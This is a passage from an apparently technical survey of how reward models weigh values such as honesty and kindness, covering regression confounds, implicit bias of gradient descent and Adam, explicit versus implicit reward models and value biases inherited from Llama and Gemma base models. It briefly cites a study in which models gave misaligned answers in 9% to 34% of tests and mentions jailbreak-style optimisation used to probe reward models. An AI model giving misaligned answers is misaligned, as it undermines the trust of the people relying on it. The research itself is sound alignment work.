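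Revel and colleagues followed a common rule and dropped any feature with a factor above 5. In the two-value example, the rule would drop a feature once ρ passed 0.89. At ρ = 0.9, dropping kindness would leave honesty with a coefficient of 0.975 for reward model A and 0.925 for B. Honesty's coefficient absorbs the effect of kindness, so the large difference between the models almost disappears.

Errors in the labels can distort the estimated weights in a similar way, even when the regression includes every feature. Suppose ρ is 0.8, kindness is labelled perfectly, and the honesty labels contain random error with a quarter of the variance of honesty. With unlimited data, the regression would estimate reward model A's weights as 0.44 for honesty and 0.50 for kindness, when the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. It assigns some of honesty's weight to kindness because kindness helps predict the part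 of honesty that the labels miss.

This much error is plausible. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models label 1% of the data, the models' labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, but on sentiment and eloquence the agreement was in some cases no better than chance.

During training, the missing information concerns what people want, so only people can supply it. But a finished reward model gives a definite score to any text, so researchers measuring it can themselves write texts with combinations of features that never appeared in the preference data.

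#### Editing one feature at a time

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses, changing only one attribute, but it also corrected typos, which raised the reward model's score. They therefore had it rewrite each response twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the effect of the corrections cancels out.

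To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should not depend on whether a review starts with a vowel. A simple comparison of average scores and a comparison of originals with single rewrites both showed a spurious penalty, which grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite showed an effect close to zero regardless of the number of typos. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite. This suggests that some reported "length bias" came from features that accompany length.

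Editing has its own limits. The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under test. Some values are hard to separate even in principle. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) defines honesty partly as transparency about uncertainty and acknowledges that honesty and transparency overlap, so an edit that changes one while holding the other constant may have no clear meaning.

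In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. A rewriter then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the score as expected in only 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the reward model and on how the explanations were produced. Some of the explanations were probably wrong, but a behaviour may also affect the score of one response and not another.

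#### Testing on trade-off pairs

Trade-off pairs, in which one response is better on one value and worse on another, don't require a perfectly isolated edit. Reward models A and B, for example, rank the blunt and evasive replies to the short-story question in opposite orders. Varying the size of the trade-off until the two responses score equally gives the ratio of the weights. For A, the scores are equal when one response leads by one unit of honesty and the other by three units of kindness, so A gives honesty three times the weight of kindness.

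Recent work on language models uses the same idea. *Constitutional Value Potentials* builds requests that set pairs of values against each other, such as honesty and helpfulness. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) uses scenarios in which keeping a stronger promise means helping fewer people, and measures a model's priority as the share of scenarios in which it picks the option that helps more people. Each scenario appears twice with the option labels swapped, so that a habit of answering "A" isn't mistaken for a moral priority. Reward models would allow a finer measurement, because they give a score gap as well as a choice.

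Trade-off pairs may differ from ordinary pairs in other ways. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) split pairs by whether two objectives conflicted and retrained a reward model on each group. The groups also differed in size and composition, so the paper treats the comparison as descriptive rather than causal.

### When judgement is not a weighted sum

Better measurement doesn't help if there are no constant weights to find. People may care about kindness only once a reply is honest enough, or may think no amount of warmth makes up for a dangerous error.

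*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines how people combined criteria in 75,859 peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. Kitch and Shah assumed only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They then added a penalty for departing from a weighted sum and varied its strength. Of the versions they tried, the one restricted to a weighted sum had the largest prediction error on held-out reviews, and the one with no penalty had the smallest.

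An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. In hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, service had the largest effect when it rose from one star to two, but a rise from four to five in any of the criteria examined made almost no difference. The relative importance of criteria can therefore change with their level.

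A regression can mislead in such cases even without noise. Suppose a reply earns one point if it is both honest and kind, and nothing otherwise, so the two values play identical roles. Suppose also that honest but unkind replies are three times as common as kind but dishonest ones. A least-squares regression without a constant term then gives kindness three times the weight of honesty, because the many honest but unkind replies that earn nothing lower honesty's coefficient. Kitch and Shah prove that the ordering of two regression weights can even be the reverse of the true one.

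How much this matters in practice is less clear. For ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025, Kitch and Shah's flexible method reduced prediction error by only 1.8% to 4.5% compared with a linear model, and the improvements weren't statistically significant. In a separate analysis of 2024 reviews, the human curves were close to straight lines. These studies give a reason to test whether weights are constant, but they concern people rating papers and hotels, so they don't establish how neural reward models combine honesty and kindness.

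### Weights as a local description

A weighted sum can still describe a curved function accurately over a small enough region, as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve. For responses similar to those in a stated set,

change in score ≈ w₁ × change in honesty + w₂ × change in kindness

where w₁ and w₂ are the average effects measured on that set. The approximation can be checked by predicting the scores of further edited responses from the same set. If it fails, the set can be divided, for instance into medical questions and requests for feedback on writing, and each part given its own weights.

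On this view, the claim that a reward model weighs honesty three times as heavily as kindness is incomplete without the prompts and responses used and how honesty and kindness were labelled. Two neural reward models could have the same weights on the responses in their training pairs but different weights on the responses a policy later learns to write. Measuring their weights only on the training pairs would miss this disagreement, so the measurement has to include the kinds of responses the policy will produce.

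## Which weighting gradient descent selects among equals

Measuring a finished reward model can show which weighting it has, but not why training produced that weighting when others fit the training preferences about as well. The clearest answers come from a simplified case where the features stay fixed and training changes only their weights.

### When the loss has one minimum

Preference data usually contain contradictions, so every weighting ranks at least one pair the wrong way round. If no feature can also be calculated from the others, the log loss has exactly one minimum. The reason lies in the curvature matrix (or Hessian), which contains the loss's second derivatives and shows how fast the fit worsens in each direction:

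H = average over pairs of σ(gap) × σ(−gap) × ddᵀ

Here d lists the feature differences in a pair, and ddᵀ is the table of their products. Razin and colleagues derive this form for a linear head. Both σ factors are always positive, so the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes any pair's score gap. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore reaches the same weights from any starting point.

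In a flat direction, however, the position of that minimum depends heavily on which pairs happened to be in the dataset. With 1,000 pairs at ρ = 0.8, the fitted difference between the honesty and kindness weights has a standard error of about 0.22. The people's weights are equal, so chance determines which value gets the larger fitted weight. About 2% of such datasets would give weights at least 0.5 apart, as in reward models A and B. At ρ = 0.98, the standard error is 0.70 and the share rises to about 47%.

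An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, also has its largest effect in flat directions. At ρ = 0.8, the loss curves about six times as sharply when both weights rise together as when one rises as the other falls. If sampling noise has put the minimum at A's weights, adding 0.02 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss lowers the sum of the weights by about 13% but halves the difference between them, so the ratio of honesty to kindness falls from 3 to less than 2.

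Early stopping works in a similar way. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves fastest in the direction where the loss is steepest. When the sum of the weights is 93% of the way to its final value, their difference is only about a third of the way.

Early stopping and an L2 penalty can give different results. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weights along the path of gradient descent never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees from those given by a matching L2 penalty. That bound still allows large disagreements about values, since only 27 degrees separate A from equal weights. For linear regression, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that a well-tuned penalty can come close to the best possible error, while well-tuned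 early stopping cannot.

In an exact tie, the loss has no slope in the tied direction, so gradient descent leaves the difference between the two weights at its starting value. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the corresponding result for linear regression, where training ends at the minimum closest to the starting point. But even a tiny L2 penalty would eventually pull the two weights together.

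### When the training pairs can be separated

A large reward model can often rank all its training pairs as labeled, even when some of the labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues show that this is almost certain in their setting once the parameters outnumber the training examples. Statisticians call such data separable. Scaling up a weighting that ranks every pair as labeled always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite size. The ratios between the weights still converge, and these ratios determine how the model ranks responses.

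Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where they settle. The weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which is the answer to this problem:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ², subject to a score gap of at least 1 on every training pair

The starting point does not affect the limit, and neither does the step size if it is small enough. As the weights grow, the loss on a pair shrinks exponentially with its score gap. The pairs with the smallest gaps soon account for nearly all the remaining loss, so they determine how the weights change.

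A handful of close pairs can therefore determine a reward model's values. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 training pairs the chosen response leads by 1.2 on honesty and 0.8 on kindness, like the warm and accurate reply in the short-story example. In the last pair it leads by only 0.2 on honesty and 0.6 on kindness. Weights of 0.5 on honesty and 1.5 on kindness give the last pair a gap of 1 and the others a gap of 1.8, and no smaller weights meet the condition. That single pair makes gradient descent approach reward model B's three-to-one ratio in favour of kindness. If the chosen response in that pair led by 0.6 on honesty and 0.2 on kindness instead, gradient descent would approach reward model A's ratio.

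In practice, training may end long before the weights get close to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to that direction typically shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. To halve the distance, a developer would have to square the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 chat preferences received only about 300 updates.

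The stopping rule can then affect the weighting. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between the 50th pass and the last, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. A developer who watched the loss would have stopped much earlier than one who watched the accuracy.

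Longer training isn't always better, either. Wu and colleagues proved that when labels are noisy and features outnumber examples, gradient descent stopped at the right time approaches the true choice probabilities as the data grow, but gradient descent run to convergence has an unbounded log loss. The right time depends on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know, so the theorem doesn't give a practical stopping rule.

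#### The effect of the optimiser

Razin and colleagues, like many developers, used the optimiser Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that this leads to a different maximum-margin solution, which keeps the largest single weight as small as possible instead of the sum of squared weights. On the 1,000 pairs above, Adam would give honesty and kindness equal weights of 1.25, while gradient descent with the same loss would approach B's ratio.

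That proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied steps that use one example at a time, which is closer to ordinary small-batch training. They constructed datasets on which this version of Adam converges to the same solution as gradient descent, and found that in general the limit depends on the data. They also cite earlier work in which the limit changes because of the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. So even with fixed features, the data and the loss aren't enough to predict the weighting.

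### How a feature's strength affects its weight

So far the reward model has had equally easy access to honesty and kindness. A real hidden representation may encode one of them more strongly, meaning that the same change in the response shifts the activations that encode it further.

Suppose that ρ is exactly one and that the hidden representation encodes honesty three times as strongly as kindness. When a pair differs by d on both values, the last layer receives differences of 3d and d. If it multiplies them by coefficients u₁ and u₂, then

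score gap = 3d × u₁ + d × u₂

Each step of gradient descent changes u₁ in proportion to 3d and u₂ in proportion to d. If both start at zero, u₁ is always three times u₂. Substituting 3u₂ for u₁ gives

score gap = 9d × u₂ + d × u₂

Honesty therefore supplies nine tenths of the score. Its strength counts twice because it makes the coefficient grow faster and also enlarges the value the coefficient multiplies. In general, two tied features contribute to the score in proportion to the squares of their strengths. An L2 penalty on the coefficients would produce the same split.

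This reward model's weights on the values, scaled to sum to one, are 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for kindness. It fits the tied training pairs exactly as well as A, B or the people's own weighting, but it is more lopsided than A. In the short-story example, it scores the blunt reply 0.8 higher than the evasive one. If the hidden representation instead encoded kindness three times as strongly as honesty, the evasive reply would lead by 0.8 with the same preference data.

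The optimiser also affects the weighting. Adam's rescaling cancels the threefold difference between the gradients, so both coefficients grow at the same rate. Honesty then supplies three quarters of the score instead of nine tenths, the same as in A's weighting. This follows from the update rule that Baek and colleagues analyse, if we ignore the small constant.

When the tie is only approximate, strength affects how long training takes to separate the values but not where it ends, provided the data are not separable and there is no penalty. At ρ = 0.8, gradient descent from zero still begins with a nine-to-one split. A rough calculation that treats the loss as quadratic gives weights of about 0.83 on honesty and 0.07 on kindness after the first, fast phase of training, when the loss has fallen by about nine tenths of the possible amount. The weights then drift towards 0.5 each, about twenty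 times more slowly. A developer who stopped when the loss had nearly levelled off would get a reward model that mostly scores honesty, although the people cared equally about both values.

Most of these strengths come from the base model, before preference training begins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines this connection.

### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tests a similar idea in image classifiers. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Strength is one form of availability.

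Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two features and separately varied how often the features matched the label and how much they were amplified. The "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature matched it no more than 90% of the time, but they amplified it relative to the core feature. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

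When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on this shortcut even if it was less predictive. Adding layers increased the bias. The same pattern appeared in images where the features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the larger shape's colour was the shortcut.

Linear models, by contrast, showed little bias. This is consistent with the nine-to-one split, which requires an exact tie, a penalty or an early stop. In these datasets, the two features were correlated but distinct, and the classes overlapped. A linear model trained long enough on such data reaches a single best weighting, and amplifying a feature only shrinks its coefficient. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear response was enough to produce the bias. Neural reward models have many such layers, so the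 linear calculation may understate how much a feature's strength affects them.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a more general account of why some features come first. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. It can be broken down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets its speed of learning. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error on pattern i shrinks in proportion to

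e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the step size, λᵢ the eigenvalue and t the training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

Lim and colleagues then worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training examples fall into clusters. Clusters with more examples produced larger eigenvalues, so the network learned their features first. Those features also kept more influence on the output after training, as long as the examples within each cluster varied. A feature can therefore gain an advantage by being common in the data as well as being strongly encoded.

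Maximum-margin selection, which other researchers had blamed for shortcuts, is not the only reason networks rely on them. Lim and colleagues tested this explanation by analysing a method that penalises large outputs and so prevents the margin from growing. With a strong penalty, the network's decisions approached those of a network trained on squared error, which still relied on the shortcut.

The theory has gaps that matter for values. In the linear case, a cluster whose average lies further from zero has a larger eigenvalue but can have less influence after training, so learning speed doesn't always predict the final weight. Lim and colleagues found that for ResNet-18, a standard image network, shortcut labels were more available than the true labels on photographs of birds and celebrities. But they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result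 is less surprising.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to look for the same discrepancy in reward models. It compares how strongly a surface feature correlates with people's choices in the training data and with the reward model's choices on edited responses. If the second correlation is higher, the reward model relies on the feature more than the feature's predictivity justifies.

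### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a small design choice can settle a tie between reward models. They compared two ways of obtaining a score from the same language model. An explicit reward model uses the linear head described earlier. An implicit reward model has no head, and its score depends on how much training has changed the probability of the response:

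score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a fixed number. This is the score implied by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model.

Both types used the same training pairs, loss and starting language models. The experiment covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds. One version used 2,000 training pairs from the chat dataset UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. Both types separated the training data almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy.

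Razin and colleagues then tested the reward models on new pairs, on GPT-4.1's paraphrases and translations of the chat test pairs, and on other subjects. The table gives average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
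| Chat | Chat pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit and implicit reward models trained on mathematics come closest to A and B, because their accuracies on familiar pairs were almost identical. On mathematics from another benchmark, which presents similar content in a different form, the explicit models were nearly perfect and the implicit ones did barely better than chance. The chat results are a weaker example of a tie, because the explicit models were already ten points better on familiar data.

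The implicit models did better on code, however, after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues do not determine why.

#### Why the two types differ

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a few fixed phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes". Both types ranked the original phrases perfectly. When the test replaced "yes" with words such as "certainly", the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

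In an explicit model with a fixed hidden representation, one training step raises a new response's score if that response's representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so their scores move together.

In an implicit reward model, a gradient descent step raises the probability of the particular tokens (words or parts of words) in the chosen response. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, and so lower the score of a response that means the same thing.

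Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for fixed representations and one-token responses. An implicit model scores exactly 50% on pairs of tokens absent from training, however long it trains. An explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the maximum-margin solution does. In the agreement experiment, they calculated that solution from the models' hidden representations before reward training. It ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for models that had already learned to follow instructions, and about 97% for the others. So the maximum-margin solution predicted how real reward models would generalise, though on a very simple task.

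They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models classified 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, though they never produced a valid route themselves.

Results on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, fit the same pattern. An implicit reward model built with DPO averaged 55%, while four explicit ones averaged between 62% and 70%. But the models differed in much more than how they compute a score, so the gap can't be attributed to that alone.

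### What carries over to values

The maximum-margin theorem and the nine-to-one split are exact, but they assume that the features don't change during training. Developers usually train every layer of a reward model, which can change the strength of each feature. Vardi reviews proofs that certain deep networks also tend towards a maximum margin, but that margin is measured across all their parameters and doesn't give a simple rule about features. These proofs exclude networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, and modern language models have them. No theorem yet predicts how a fully trained neural reward model will weigh honesty against kindness.

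The experiments show that availability affects what small networks and image classifiers learn, and that explicit and implicit reward models can fit the same preferences but generalise differently. The features in those experiments were shapes, backgrounds and word choice. Applying the results to moral values is a plausible extrapolation, because the optimiser responds only to how a feature is encoded and how it varies in the data. For example, a reward model might learn to reward phrases that sound candid even though the labellers were rewarding honesty.

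## How the pretrained model shapes the weighting

Developers rarely pretrain a language model just to build a reward model. Most leading public reward models start from a few open families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. If these base models encode value-relevant features with different strengths, two developers who start from different base models could get different weightings even with the same preference data and settings.

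### Scoring every one-word answer

A comparison of reward models depends on which responses they score, and a researcher who picks the responses may miss the revealing ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem with exhaustive token search. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score. This search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses. It covers about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

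Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten reward models that ranked highly on the public benchmark RewardBench. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

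It is harder to say how much of the variation among all ten models comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens, then tested whether pairs were more alike when they shared a base model, a developer, a similar size or a similar RewardBench rank. On its own, the base model explained 27% of the variation. In the best-fitting regression, however, RewardBench rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. Ten models are too few to separate these influences well. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

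### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by the same researchers and two colleagues, used word lists that psychologists had validated instead of informally reading the top-scoring words. Its main list covers two broad dimensions of human values, agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", while communion concerns relationships and includes "love", "family" and "friendship". The published dictionary contains word stems. The researchers expanded these by hand into 963 words because automatic completion would have turned the stem "win" into "winter".

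The ten reward models then scored the list's 162 nouns as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the best thing in the world in slightly different wordings, and the other half asked for the worst. For each model and question, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. Ranks can be compared across models even though the models' scores have different scales.

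On a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On a question about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal makes it unlikely that each family simply scores certain words highly regardless of the question.

The averages of the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The families overlap considerably. If both sets of ranks were normally distributed, a random value from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

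Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, were less consistent. On the "best" questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the "worst" questions, only the result for care clearly reversed. Authority, loyalty and sanctity words showed the same pattern on both kinds of question, so those differences may have little to do with what the models treat as good.

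### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already be present in the language models they are built on. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, including the reversal on the "worst" questions. It appeared in the original pretrained models as well as in Google's and Meta's instruction-tuned versions, so it predates the instruction tuning.

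They also compared the models across all the tokens that the two vocabularies share. The formula for an implicit reward model can also compare two separate language models, with Gemma as the "before" model and Llama as the "after" model. The plain ratio of probabilities gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied its logarithm by the token's average probability:

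score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.2 scores 0.25. A token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a far larger ratio but scores only 0.000007.

Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest on the "greatest thing" question, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

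Researchers don't yet know how the difference in these probabilities carries over into a reward model's scores. A language model computes the probability of "Freedom" from its hidden representation of the question, before the word appears, while a reward model computes its score from the hidden representation after the word. The probability and the score could agree because the base model encodes some features more strongly, as in the nine-to-one example, but nobody has measured those strengths for agency and communion.

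Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. After adjusting for how positive each word is, they still found a significant effect in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and in eight on the "worst thing" question. This is another sign of inheritance from the pretrained model, because word frequency strongly affects what a language model learns to predict but has no obvious bearing on the quality of an answer.

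### Identical preferences, different base models

The public reward models differ in more than their base models, so *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes new ones trained for the study. These started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data, loss and settings for both. One pair trained on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, and others trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The table also includes a pair of public reward models that other developers trained by a different method, and an exploratory test with Qwen2.5 3B.

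| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, different method | Over 630,000 | Remained large |

In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and stabilised about a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "decision". The preference data therefore moved the two models closer together, but a gap remained.

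The early narrowing fits the two-value example, in which the more strongly encoded value receives too much weight at first and then loses some of it. The plateau is harder to explain, because with fixed features and a near tie, the weights would keep drifting until they reached the best fit. The Skywork pairs may contain almost no further information about agency and communion, which would make the remaining difference close to an exact tie. Alternatively, the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), may have restricted how far the models could move, because it freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training every weight might have closed the gap with less data.

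The figure of 100,000 pairs is also specific to this set-up. Every run went through its data twice, so runs with more data also trained for longer (about 13,000 steps for 106,000 pairs and 1,600 for 13,000 pairs). Extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because in the Skywork runs the gap stopped closing long before training ended. With Qwen, whose reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's, the gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened.

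A large dataset doesn't guarantee convergence. The models trained on over 630,000 pairs still weigh values differently, though their training method may be responsible. Their developers kept the base model's word-predicting layer and added a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the hidden representation's ability to generate text. Preserving that ability could also preserve the base model's biases. The researchers note that separating the base model's effect from the regulariser's would need more targeted experiments.

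### From word rankings to behaviour

Researchers can search every possible one-word answer, but people seldom ask a chatbot for a single word. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation technique from research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extend the search to longer responses, and found broadly similar patterns. However, strings of tokens optimised for a high score may have little in common with ordinary replies.

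Reward models that share a base model can also disagree widely. Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models rank several thousand people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

A word's rank does not measure how much weight a reward model gives to a value-relevant feature. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" does not necessarily favour replies that respect a user's independence over replies that comfort the user. Agency and communion also do not correspond to honesty and kindness. To connect these rankings to behaviour, researchers would have to score trade-off pairs with the same reward models, or train policies against those models and compare the results.

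#### Honesty and kindness in policies

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the two-value example, though it studies policies instead of reward models. In its stories, someone who has baked a cake or written a poem asks a knowledgeable friend for an opinion. The model is given the friend's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". In an earlier study, people who wanted to be both informative and kind about a bad cake tended to choose indirect remarks like "not amazing".

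A theory of polite speech from cognitive science turns these choices into weights. It assumes that the probability of each remark is proportional to

exp(α × [w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × social value + w₃ × presentation])

Informativeness measures how well a listener could infer the true opinion from the remark, and social value is the rating the listener would infer on average. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance between information and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Murthy and colleagues estimated all these quantities from the models' answers.

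Researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They trained each model on each dataset with DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. The weights the models placed on different values changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness, and HH-RLHF to more weight on social value. But with either dataset, Qwen placed more weight on informativeness and less on presentation than Llama did, and the two profiles did not converge.

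One partial exception was the balance that the speaker wants to project, which reached about 70% towards information in all the PPO runs, whatever the base model. Those runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may have made the policies more similar. Both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the lasting differences could come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

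#### Pretraining and later training compared

Swapping fine-tuning data between models helps separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is described as a mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and changing the random seed of fine-tuning had only a small effect. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

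*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining text. After identical later training, a model that had seen extra positive discussion of AI alignment gave misaligned answers in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Imitation alone does not explain the effect, because a model that had seen extra discussion of misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the model trained on unfiltered text, though more misaligned than the one that had seen the positive discussion.

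Other results suggest that later training plays a larger role. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, changed these positions quickly. On one dataset of chatbot conversations, it raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Preference training afterwards usually had a smaller effect, although one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

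Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the preference data. In standard datasets, the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same values, so training on them would leave a reward model's inherited weighting of those values largely unchanged. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training did change the models' positions.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of the base model and later training, using three base models and five training sequences. They used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently, and varied the share of training examples that matched each group. The trained models often exaggerated the imbalance in their data, and the degree of exaggeration depended more on the training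 sequence than on the base model.

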